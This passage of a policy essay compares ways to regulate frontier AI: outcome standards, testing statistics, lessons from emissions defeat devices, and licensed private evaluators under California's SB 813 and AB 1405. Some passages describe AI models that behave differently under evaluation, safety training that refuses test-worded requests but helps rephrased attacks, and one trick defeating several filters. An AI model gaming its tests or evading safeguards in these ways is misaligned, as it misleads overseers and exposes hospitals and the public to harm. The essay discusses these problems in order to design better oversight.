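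The two sides may disagree less about what to do first. Bommasani and colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues also criticise, ask for strong evidence mainly before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. A ban on a model would be highly committal, but a duty to report accidents wouldn't be. Casper and colleagues mostly propose milder rules, designed to help governments identify and study risks.

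They want developers to document dangers in discoverable records, which an opponent in a lawsuit can demand to see. This would also help courts, because a hospital suing developer A could show that A had known about the weakness and decided not to test for it. But a developer that feared such records might avoid looking for weaknesses, so the duty to keep records would have to come with a duty to test.

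## When does an outcome standard need a central evaluator?

Liability lets many courts judge harm one case at a time, so no single agency has to decide whether an AI model is safe. A law against releasing models that could cause a catastrophe can't work that way, because somebody has to decide before the release whether a model could cause one. Whoever decides will probably know less about the model than its developer does, so Hayek's objection to central planners applies here too.

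To apply an outcome standard, people choose the outcome, choose a measure of it, observe the result, attribute it to a system, compare it with the limit and impose a consequence. These six steps are very different for a billing tool that sends hospital patients the wrong invoices than for a nationwide attack on hospitals.

| Step | Faulty billing tool, judged afterwards | National hospital attack, judged before release |
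|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome | Existing law already covers overcharging | The legislature decides which attacks count |
| Choose a measure | Dollars overcharged | Added yearly chance of an attack costing over $100 million |
| Observe the result | Patients and hospital staff check the invoices | Nobody can observe it yet, so analysts estimate it |
| Attribute it to a system | The hospital knows which tool produced the invoices | Analysts compare the risk with the model and without it |
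| Compare it with the limit | A court does this if the parties disagree | Somebody decides whether the estimate is believable and low enough |
| Impose a consequence | The developer pays, or the hospital changes supplier | The developer delays, restricts or cancels the release |

The hospital, its patients and the developer can deal with most billing errors themselves. An insurer can charge a careless developer more, and a court is needed only to settle disputes. Two courts could measure the loss slightly differently without doing much harm. With the attack, once a measure is chosen, every later step depends on an estimate that the developer has a reason to keep low.

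Some authority has to choose the outcome in both cases, but a legislature can do this without evaluating any AI systems. It can still easily choose badly. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes US rules that required medicine containers to be hard for children to open. Adults struggled with them too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A cyberattack law that counted only attacks could backfire in a similar way. Developers might block every question about hospital security, and the hospitals' own staff would then find fewer weaknesses.

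A central authority that chooses the measure can spread one mistake across a whole industry. The first US performance test for airbags used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, airbags designed to meet the standard killed many children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required dummies of different sizes.

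### Loose and tight standards

Who has to exercise judgement depends partly on how precisely the legislature words the standard. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of plants growing beside a railway. A loosely specified standard might require the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tightly specified one might require a gap of at least three feet between the plants and the track.

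Anyone with a tape measure can check a three-foot gap, but two inspectors may disagree about whether a bush is a fire hazard. Under the tight standard, the official who chose three feet has already made that judgement for every railway in the country.

A loose version of the cyberattack law might forbid developers from creating an unreasonable risk of a hospital attack. A tight version might forbid the release of any model that breaks into a replica hospital network in more than 5% of 200 attempts. A clerk could apply the tight version by checking whether the model broke in more than 10 times. But whoever chose 5% would have to know how success on the replica relates to damage in real hospitals. Officials who set pollution limits similarly need to know how emissions affect people's health.

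In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese classifies rules by whether they prescribe actions or results, and by whether they target one cause of a problem or the whole problem. The versions of the cyberattack law fit his categories as follows.

| | Prescribes an action | Prescribes a result |
|---|---|---|
| Targets one cause | Install a specified filter | Keep the model's success rate on the replica network at or below 5% |
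| Targets the whole problem | Write and follow a plan to prevent attacks | Don't help anyone cause serious damage |

Coglianese uses "performance-based" only for rules like the replica test, and he groups liability with the general duty not to help cause serious damage. That duty is closest to what the legislature wants, but nobody can measure compliance with it before an attack. The replica test is easy to apply in advance, though a model could pass it and still be dangerous in some other way.

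Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, adds that standards differ in who has to prove compliance. If an agency must prove that a model is dangerous, it may need evidence that only the developer has. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, the agency can wait for the evidence and judge it, but some safe models will stay off the market because nobody can prove they are safe.

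### Who notices the harm?

Courts, users and insurers can judge a realised outcome only if somebody notices it and traces it to the right system. Patients can often spot a wrong invoice. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source. Hugging Face knew about the damage but couldn't hold a developer responsible until somebody had worked out whose agents had caused it. In another incident that year, the Australian government took months to learn of access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

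A central body that matched victims' reports with developers' logs wouldn't have to judge whether any model was safe. Once the hospital or Hugging Face knows whose system was involved, it can sue like any other victim.

Customers also need to be free to test what they buy. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up whose licence would have prohibited a law school from conducting any "test or review" of its product. The two sides removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. If a hospital signed a contract like that, it might not find out how often the billing tool made mistakes until patients complained. US federal agencies have to make sure their contracts let them test certain AI systems. A law that gave private customers the same right would make outcomes easier to observe without creating a central evaluator.

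Counting harms takes more central coordination when the law limits their rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that incident databases usually record the number of reported harms but not the number of opportunities for harm. Suppose hospitals report 30 serious mistakes by drug-ordering agents in one year and 60 in the next. The rate doubled from 3 to 6 per million if the number of orders stayed at 10 million, but halved to 1.5 per million if orders rose to 40 million.

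A court can compensate a patient without knowing how many orders the agent got right, but a regulator that wants to compare agents or limit their failure rate needs that number. The regulator also has to decide what to count. In healthcare, Santoro suggests counting every output an AI system produces, every clinical decision it assists, or every patient encounter in which it is active.

Suppose a diagnostic system produces 6 million outputs, assists 300,000 decisions, is active in 40,000 encounters and contributes to harm in 12 patients. Its harm rate is 2 per million outputs, 40 per million decisions or 300 per million encounters. It would meet a limit of 100 per million on the first two measures but exceed it on the third. If developers could choose the measure, each would probably pick the one that made its product look safest.

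Even a well-defined rate doesn't show that the AI system caused the harm, because some patients would have suffered it anyway. To estimate the system's effect, the regulator would have to compare patients whose doctors used it with similar patients whose doctors didn't use AI. Santoro also wants rates broken down by characteristics such as race and insurance status, since a good average can hide bad results for some patients. These measurements are difficult, but they concern events that have already happened, and many hospitals and researchers can help collect the data.

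### Why a catastrophe requires a prediction

People can judge the billing tool afterwards because wrong invoices are common enough to learn from, the people who receive them can see them, and the developer can afford to repay the losses. A national attack on hospitals would also be visible, but it might happen only once, and the developer could not make up for patients' deaths with money. A law to prevent such an attack therefore has to use predicted outcomes, and somebody has to judge whether the prediction is good enough.

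The developer is an obvious candidate to evaluate a model because it knows the model best, but it also profits from releasing it. Insurers care about losses only up to the limit of their cover. Hospitals can refuse to buy a model they distrust, but this won't protect them from an attacker who uses it.

A legislature could appoint several evaluators instead of one, but it would still have to decide how to combine their opinions. Suppose three evaluators each approve a dangerous model by mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer needs only one approval and can try all three evaluators, it will get a dangerous model approved 27% of the time. If it needs all three approvals, that falls to 0.1%. But if each evaluator also rejects a safe model 10% of the time, requiring all three approvals would block 27% of safe models.

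One release exposes hospitals everywhere, including those that trusted an evaluator who objected to it. Many people can contribute evidence and arguments, but there must be one authoritative legal decision on whether the release may go ahead. This is the strongest case for a central evaluator, and it applies whether an agency, a court or a panel makes the final decision. Licensed private evaluators could do much of the evaluation, but a developer free to choose among them could look for the most lenient.

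The risk threshold that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose is a standard of this kind. It can consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity. For example, the cyberattack law might allow an added yearly chance of 1 in 100 for an attack costing $100 million, but only 1 in 10,000 for one costing $10 billion.

Other industries often use two limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between the two limits, many industries require companies to reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. For these risks, an evaluator has to judge costs and benefits as well as probabilities, even though the limits are exact numbers.

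A good reason to set the limits in advance is that a developer that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. However, a fixed limit gives the developer an incentive to produce a low risk estimate instead. The regulator must also decide how to weigh potential harm against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and what to do when the estimate is very uncertain.

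Because AI risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For now, they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test. This advice is sensible, but if exceeding a risk threshold doesn't automatically block a release, the evaluator has to weigh the risk estimate against other considerations.

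### How many tests would it take?

Testing alone can't usually show that a rare failure is rare enough. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, they need enough trials that a model with a failure rate of p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

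(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a small failure rate p, this takes about 3 ÷ p trials without a failure, or about 3 million if p is one in a million.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

If one trial failed, showing a failure rate of one in a million would take about 4.7 million trials. If the developer changed the model to fix that failure, the earlier trials might no longer count, because the new version could fail in other ways.

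Checking by flight testing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take about 3 billion hours of flying, or 342,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they can test. If an aircraft crashes only when three independent parts fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in that hour, the chance of a crash is one in a billion.

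A developer could try the same method with safeguards. If three filters each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous request in a million will get past all three. Testers could check each filter with a few hundred requests. But if the same trick works on all three, the combined failure rate could be close to 1 in 100. An evaluator would therefore have to understand how the filters work, in addition to seeing their individual test scores.

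Software testers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run many copies of a model at once. If each trial took ten minutes, 1,000 copies could finish 3 million trials in about three weeks. Making the trials independent and realistic would be much harder. Repeating the same ten requests 300,000 times each would reveal little about how the model handles other requests. Attackers also search for requests that work and reuse them, rather than choosing requests at random, so a model with a very low average failure rate could still be easy to misuse.

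The limit also has to depend on how much people use the model. If it receives a billion requests a week, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures a week. Most of them might be harmless, but the evaluator would have to estimate how many could lead to a catastrophe. That estimate requires denominators that most incident data lack.

When testing isn't enough, evaluators use models of how a disaster could happen. The regulators and researchers whose discussion Coglianese and colleagues summarise knew such models from fire safety, where a computer simulation of a burning building depends on assumptions about how people react to an alarm, and somebody has to decide what temperature is acceptable. Some participants objected that formal risk assessment needs a lot of data. Others replied that it is most useful when data are scarce, because officials must decide anyway and the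 method requires them to state their assumptions. Both points apply to AI, where a careful estimate is better than an unexplained guess but shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

### Does judging a result take less knowledge?

Defenders of outcome standards can reply to Hayek that an evaluator doesn't need to know how to build a safe model, just as a diner can tell a meal is bad without knowing how to cook it. This reply holds when the result has already happened. A court can find that patients paid too much without understanding how the billing tool calculated their invoices.

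An outcome standard works much less well when the outcome has to be predicted. To judge whether a new model is likely to help someone attack a hospital, the evaluator has to know how the model's safeguards work, how attackers might get round them and how well hospitals defend themselves. An official writing a design rule would need much of the same knowledge. Coglianese and colleagues report that some participants thought a good performance standard and a good prescriptive standard might require very similar information.

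An outcome standard can turn into a design rule. A nuclear regulator might set an overall level of safety but require operators to demonstrate it with a particular kind of computer model. If the regulator must approve every detail of that model, operators may have little freedom left. Similarly, an AI evaluator that accepted only one method of estimating cyber risk could push developers towards the safeguards that scored well under that method.

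Judging a prediction still takes somewhat less knowledge than prescribing a method for everyone, because the evaluator examines one model at a time, while a design rule has to suit models nobody has built yet. If the developer has the burden of proof, the evaluator can also reject a weak argument without knowing the right answer. It might notice, for example, that the developer tested each filter separately but never all three together.

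Design rules don't avoid the problem either. Some workshop participants called these prescriptive standards a "fig leaf" for uncertainty, because officials may have no idea how much safety the required equipment provides. Design rules are best suited to high-risk situations where existing technology works well. For instance, the government could require developers to protect unreleased models with proven security measures, without asking each developer to calculate the risk of theft.

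Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge applies to the evaluator too, especially when the relevant knowledge changes after the decision. A building that was safe as an office may need different fire protection as a nightclub, and a model that was safe when only banks used it may become dangerous when anyone can connect it to hospital computers. An approval should therefore expire or require review when circumstances change.

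As predictive models become more complicated, fewer people can understand them, so officials find it even harder to avoid deferring to the companies they regulate. Ho and colleagues treat independence and resources as the two main institutional challenges for AI evaluation.

### When the official test becomes the target

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had many advantages that an AI evaluator would lack. It could measure pollution directly, test engines as often as it liked and punish companies that cheated. Yet diesel manufacturers evaded its tests on a huge scale at least twice.

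*The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) traces the earlier case, involving heavy-truck engines. Manufacturers had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can cause asthma attacks and premature death. The EPA checked compliance in a laboratory, where each engine ran at more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force. The engines' onboard computers kept emissions low under these conditions, but after a while on the open road they changed the settings to improve fuel economy and responsiveness, and emissions rose.

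The figures come from the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) and from EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

| | Truck engines, 1990s | Volkswagen cars, model years 2009–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Number sold | About 1.3 million | About 590,000 in the US |
| How they passed | Emission controls worked in a 20-minute test but not in normal highway driving | Software recognised the test and turned the controls fully on |
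| Emissions on the road | Up to 3 times the limit | Up to 40 times the limit |
| Penalties | $83.4 million, within a settlement of over $1 billion | A $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion for civil claims, besides other settlements |

The seven truck-engine companies made 95% of the heavy diesel engines sold in the United States. In 1998 alone, the affected engines emitted more than 1.3 million tons of extra nitrogen oxides, as much as 65 million cars would have produced. Coglianese and Nash add in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that this pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. The manufacturers denied that their software was an illegal "defeat device", and the case was settled without a court ruling on the question.

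The law was meant to produce clean air, but in practice manufacturers had to pass a test. The freedom an outcome standard gives companies to find cheaper ways of achieving the result also lets them find cheaper ways of passing the test. Every manufacturer knew what the EPA would measure, so one trick could work for years, as Volkswagen's did for nearly seven.

The EPA had a chance to learn from the truck case. The 1998 settlement required those manufacturers to pass additional tests designed to catch new defeat devices. But the agency did not announce that it would add screening for defeat devices to its own compliance checks until September 2015, a week after it accused Volkswagen. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the EPA could readily have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal.

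The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, funded the tests that exposed Volkswagen. The tests were meant to show European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving, not to catch the company. ICCT awarded researchers at West Virginia University about $69,387 to measure emissions from cars on American roads, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount.

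ICCT gave these results to the EPA and California's air regulator, which investigated further. The outsiders could measure emissions differently from the official test, but a central evaluator was still needed to fine Volkswagen and make it repair the cars. The case is therefore a better argument for letting many people check the evaluator's results than for abolishing the evaluator.

Outsiders testing AI would have a harder job than the West Virginia team. They could compare a model's behaviour in official tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, and a large difference would be a warning. But they couldn't keep running the model until it caused a catastrophe, and a rare failure might not appear in any test, official or otherwise.

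### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that AI makes the Volkswagen problem worse. Volkswagen's engineers had to design software that recognised the emissions test, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anybody instructing it to. The essay calls this a measurement trap, another name for the Goodhart problem, in which people or systems optimise for a measure.

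A model's parameters don't normally change during a test, so the essay overstates its case when it claims that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while they are taking it. For a model to adapt to the test, somebody has to train it further or select a version that scored well. Developers constantly do both, and they don't have to intend to cheat. If a company keeps the version that refuses the most requests on a standard safety test, that version may refuse requests worded like the test's but help an attacker who phrases them differently.

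The usual solution is to replace a test when it stops working. The essay accepts that better tests are necessary but argues that institutions should also study why the old ones failed. It suggests using several measures that trade off against each other, reviewers with different incentives, and a sunset clause under which a test loses its official status unless someone shows that it still works. For the cyberattack law, one measure might count successful break-ins to the replica network while another counts the legitimate security requests that the model refuses, so a developer could not do well on both by making the model refuse everything.

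These suggestions would make the trap less dangerous, but they wouldn't remove the need for judgement. If a model did well on one measure and badly on another, somebody would have to decide which mattered more. Somebody would also have to decide whether a test still worked, and developers might defend it or call it obsolete depending on whether their own models had passed.

The essay also recommends specifying how people make decisions and who takes part, instead of fixing the desired outcome in advance. That would move the law from an outcome standard towards management-based regulation, which makes sense where nobody can measure the outcome properly.

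Evidence collected after a model's release could help show when a test has stopped working. If a model passed the official test but helped with dozens of small break-ins in its first month, the evaluator should doubt both the model and the test. The essay cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring afterwards was still underdeveloped.

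### A standard with a human benchmark

An evaluator's job can be much easier when people already do the same task. For example, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a loosely specified outcome standard that doesn't prescribe cameras, lasers or a particular kind of software.

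British courts have long used almost the same words as "careful and competent" to judge human drivers, so nobody has to invent an acceptable level of risk from nothing. Santoro also calls self-driving cars the one area of AI where finding a good denominator is largely not a problem, because companies and regulators can count both crashes and miles.

Under the Act, the government is still a central evaluator. It authorises vehicles before they may drive themselves on public roads, and it must monitor how they perform and publish regular reports. Pedestrians can't choose which cars drive past them, so they can't rely on the judgement of the people who bought the cars.

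The statistical limit applies here too. Suppose careful human drivers had one fatal crash per 200 million miles. A company would need about 600 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better. No company could drive that far before putting its cars on the road. But if careful drivers had a minor crash every million miles, 3 million crash-free miles would show an improvement on that measure. Minor crashes are an imperfect guide to fatal ones, but they let the evaluator start with a cautious prediction and correct it as the miles accumulate. If a vehicle does badly, the government can suspend it before most of the possible harm has happened.

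A regulator could apply this approach to some other uses of AI. It could compare a drug-ordering agent with a careful and competent pharmacist, and a hospital could count the mistakes of both. But a model that might help someone shut down hospitals across the country has no comparable human counterpart. The legislature would have to decide how much additional risk to accept, and the evaluator would have to make its first decision without a record of similar attacks.

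## Can licensed private evaluators replace a central one?

A government agency may struggle to hire people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments should license private companies to do most of this work and should make AI developers pay for it. California has enacted part of the idea. In November 2026, a state panel that included Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, recommended going much further.

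Hadfield's co-author, Jack Clark, works at Anthropic, which would be one of the buyers of regulatory services. An earlier version of their proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), also listed OpenAI among Hadfield's affiliations. The proposal would let developers choose their own regulators, so it needs a good answer to the worry that they will choose lenient ones.

### How a regulatory market would work

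A law can require AI systems to be fair or robust without telling developers what to measure, whereas Canada's toy rules specify how fast a flame may spread across a doll's fabric. Hadfield and Clark call this lack of detail in AI law a "technical deficit". Governments hope that industry standards bodies will fill the gap, but most members of those bodies' technical committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards. That did little harm when the standards covered screw threads, but how much danger or discrimination to accept is a political question. Hadfield and Clark call leaving that question to industry a "democratic deficit".

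A regulatory market would try to fix both problems. For the cyberattack law, it would work like this:

1. The legislature chooses the outcome, such as that no model should materially help anyone shut down a hospital. It can state this as a number or as a general principle.
2. An agency licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods can achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer the law covers must hire one of them. The contract and the law together let the private regulator inspect the developer, set requirements and collect fines.
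4. The agency keeps checking the results. It can suspend, restrict or withdraw the licence of a private regulator that falls short.

One private regulator might attack each model's safeguards with its own software, another might hire former hackers, and a third might monitor how customers use the model. Developers could compare prices and switch between regulators. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence sets the same minimum for all of them. A regulator should gain customers if it finds a cheaper way to prevent attacks, but lose its licence if it keeps its costs down by not checking carefully.

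The last step is easiest when the government can count actual outcomes. With self-driving cars, it could set a maximum accident rate and check whether cars from one private regulator's clients crash more often than those from another's. It wouldn't have to know how either regulator reviews the cars' software.

Hadfield and Clark also describe a market in which companies red-team models that might help terrorists make biological weapons. There is no accident rate to measure, so the government would appoint experts, who would license a red-teaming company only if its work justified "high confidence" that a model was not vulnerable to this misuse. The experts would have to decide what "high confidence" meant, and would add more specific requirements as they learned.

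A private regulator could also hold licences from several governments. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven firms check facial recognition systems for bias. Three audit the training data, three test the results and one asks panels of people to judge test cases. A country that distrusts the panels can refuse to license that firm. A developer that hires a firm licensed in several countries deals with only one inspector, although each country can still set its own targets. This would appeal to frontier developers, who already face different rules in the EU and California.

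### What the government still has to know

In a market for evaluation, private firms, rather than the government, supply the knowledge of methods. Hadfield and Clark make much the same argument as Hayek did about the man on the spot. The engineers who built self-driving cars know a great deal about how they fail, and a market gives them a reason to start a firm that uses this knowledge to make cars safer. Investors, not taxpayers, lose money on methods that don't work. The agency doesn't have to decide in advance which way of testing a model is best.

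China's national standards body instead tells developers of generative AI to write at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Any official can check those numbers, and Hadfield and Clark note how quickly China produced the requirements. But every developer has to use the same kind of test, and can train its model to pass it.

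In a regulatory market, the government still chooses the outcome, which is how Hadfield and Clark want to fix the democratic deficit. The government also has to judge the private regulators, which is far harder for some outcomes than for others. It can mostly count crashes for self-driving cars, but for national attacks on hospitals it has to decide, before any attack has happened, whether a private regulator's tests would catch a dangerous model. Officials then still have to judge a predicted outcome, but by assessing the tests instead of the model.

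Judging the tests is somewhat easier, because the agency can compare testing firms. If three firms examined the same model and only one found a way to break into the replica hospital network, the agency would have some evidence that the other two's tests were weaker, without running a test of its own. Hadfield and Clark add that private regulators have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. They also expect an agency to save effort by overseeing five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies.

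That would be a saving for hospital billing tools, which many companies can make, but not for frontier models, because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

### What California has enacted

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The final version of SB 813 does not protect developers from liability or create a state AI commission, but earlier drafts differed. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises a draft under which certification might have protected developers from liability. Another draft, which the California State Assembly analysed in July, would have created the commission. Some commentary still incorrectly describes SB 813 as a failed bill or as a shield against lawsuits.

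SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies can pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result of the assessment.

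This differs greatly from a regulatory market. SB 813 sets no outcomes that AI models must achieve, and it explicitly makes hiring an IVO optional for developers. The agency can suspend or terminate an IVO's designation, but the grounds it must consider mostly concern the IVO's conduct, such as misleading reports, poor records or weak cybersecurity. The agency might treat a disastrous approval as evidence of incompetence, but the law doesn't require it to track what happens to the models an IVO has assessed.

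The agency may not learn the results of those assessments. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require the report to identify which models did badly.

A developer's main legal incentive to hire an IVO is a provision about lawsuits. If a hospital sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the model was audited under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The developer therefore still has most of its reason to be careful. An audit could also hurt the developer in court if it found a weakness that the developer then ignored.

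AB 1405 is compulsory, but it binds auditors instead of developers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that, from 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they can sell an audit of whether an AI company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. According to Mondaq, auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not review their own earlier work.

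The legislature weakened one safeguard. An early version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. An engineer who hopes to work at a frontier laboratory could therefore audit it and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Newsom sped up the schedule nine days after signing the laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to set up the register by 1 December 2027. It also calls for advice on stricter measures, including placing IVOs inside frontier laboratories and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models that an IVO would regularly check.

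### The stronger version

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the report proposes that the state set mandatory standards for safety, security and transparency, which licensed IVOs would turn into tests. The IVOs would assess large developers' models continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that verification would cover training and development as well as release.

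This is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's model, because developers would have to use an IVO and the state could revoke its licence. But the report also gives the state a power that a regulatory market can't easily delegate. Officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime.

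An IVO might supply the evidence for such an order, and several IVOs might disagree about it. The state would still have to decide within hours whether the evidence was compelling, so it would need some experts of its own. It would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, such as cutting off one group of customers instead of halting the whole model.

None of this is law. The legislature would have to pass it, and members could introduce new bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

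### Versions outside California

Connecticut's pilot programme, like SB 813, rewards developers for using an evaluator but does not require it, so the developers with the most to hide can opt out. Illinois's audits will be compulsory, but the auditors will check whether developers comply with their own plans.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would divide companies into tiers and test whether those in the top tier had adequately mitigated catastrophic risk. "Adequately" is vague, so the law's effect would depend heavily on who interpreted it. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it before newly elected members take office in January 2027. Representative Josh Gottheimer has instead proposed mandatory government review, which would require the government to build much of the expertise that a regulatory market would buy.

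Some developers have promised to accept outside scrutiny though no law requires it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see how a developer uses a model internally, which regulators now struggle to find out. But they would work every day beside the people they were judging, and a company that volunteers for scrutiny can set the terms.

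Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard? | Must developers use an evaluator? | What happens to a bad evaluator? |
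|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's model | The government, as an outcome | Yes | It can lose its licence |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state identifies standards for evaluators but sets no outcome for models | No | It can lose its IVO status or its place on the register |
| California's November report | The state | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | It can lose its licence |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Mostly the developer | Only because they promised to | The developer can replace it |
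| White House accord | Mostly the companies | Only because they promised to | The company can replace it |

### Would developers choose lenient evaluators?

A developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model will usually prefer an evaluator that approves it, and evaluators know this even if nobody offers them a bribe. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. METR is a non-profit with a reputation for independence, so a company that depended on audit fees might feel the pressure more strongly.

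Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to counteract this. Suppose an evaluator has a licence worth $50 million in future profits and can earn an extra $2 million a year by being lenient, because a developer would otherwise go to a rival. If it is strict, there is a 0.1% chance each year that a model it approved will cause a catastrophe and cost it the licence. If it is lenient, the chance is 1%. Leniency therefore adds 0.9% of $50 million, or $450,000, to its expected annual losses. The evaluator still gains $1.55 million a year from being lenient, even though this makes a catastrophe ten times as likely.

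The threat works much better for common harms. If lenient approval of drug-ordering agents led to dozens of extra mistakes in hospitals every month, the agency would soon notice and could withdraw the licence within a year, a loss that would outweigh the $2 million.

Competition doesn't reveal which evaluators are accurate either if the harm is rare. Suppose a strict evaluator and a lenient one each oversee five models for ten years, and each model's yearly risk of catastrophe is again 0.1% under the strict evaluator and 1% under the lenient one. The strict evaluator has a 95% chance of a record without a catastrophe, and the lenient one has a 61% chance. The government probably couldn't tell them apart from their records, and developers would have a strong incentive to hire the cheaper or more agreeable one.

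The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies can't support a competitive market of private regulators. With six developers and three evaluators, each evaluator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income, so a client can ask for favours. Officials might also hesitate to revoke an evaluator's licence, because the other two would have to take on its clients at short notice.

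There may also be too few good evaluators. When California legislators debated AB 1405, a representative of the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the shortage of standards is real. A supporter compared AI audits to audited financial statements. But accountants have had a long time to agree on how to define profit, while AI evaluators still disagree about whether cheating on a test counts as failing it.

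To save money, SB 813 lets the agency accept audits done for other purposes if they meet substantially similar requirements. Mondaq suggests that work under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, might qualify. But Hadfield and Clark criticise it for leaving all the technical detail to the company. If the agency accepted such audits too readily, a developer could get credit for having a policy on cyberattacks without anybody measuring whether its model could carry one out.

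### Credit ratings before 2008

Hadfield and Clark cite credit-rating agencies as a warning. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so the banks badly wanted the top rating, triple-A.

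The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's gave 30 of these ratings every working day, or roughly 7,500 in the year, and agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year. A triple-A rating meant that a security had almost no risk, though a downgrade doesn't mean that investors lost everything.

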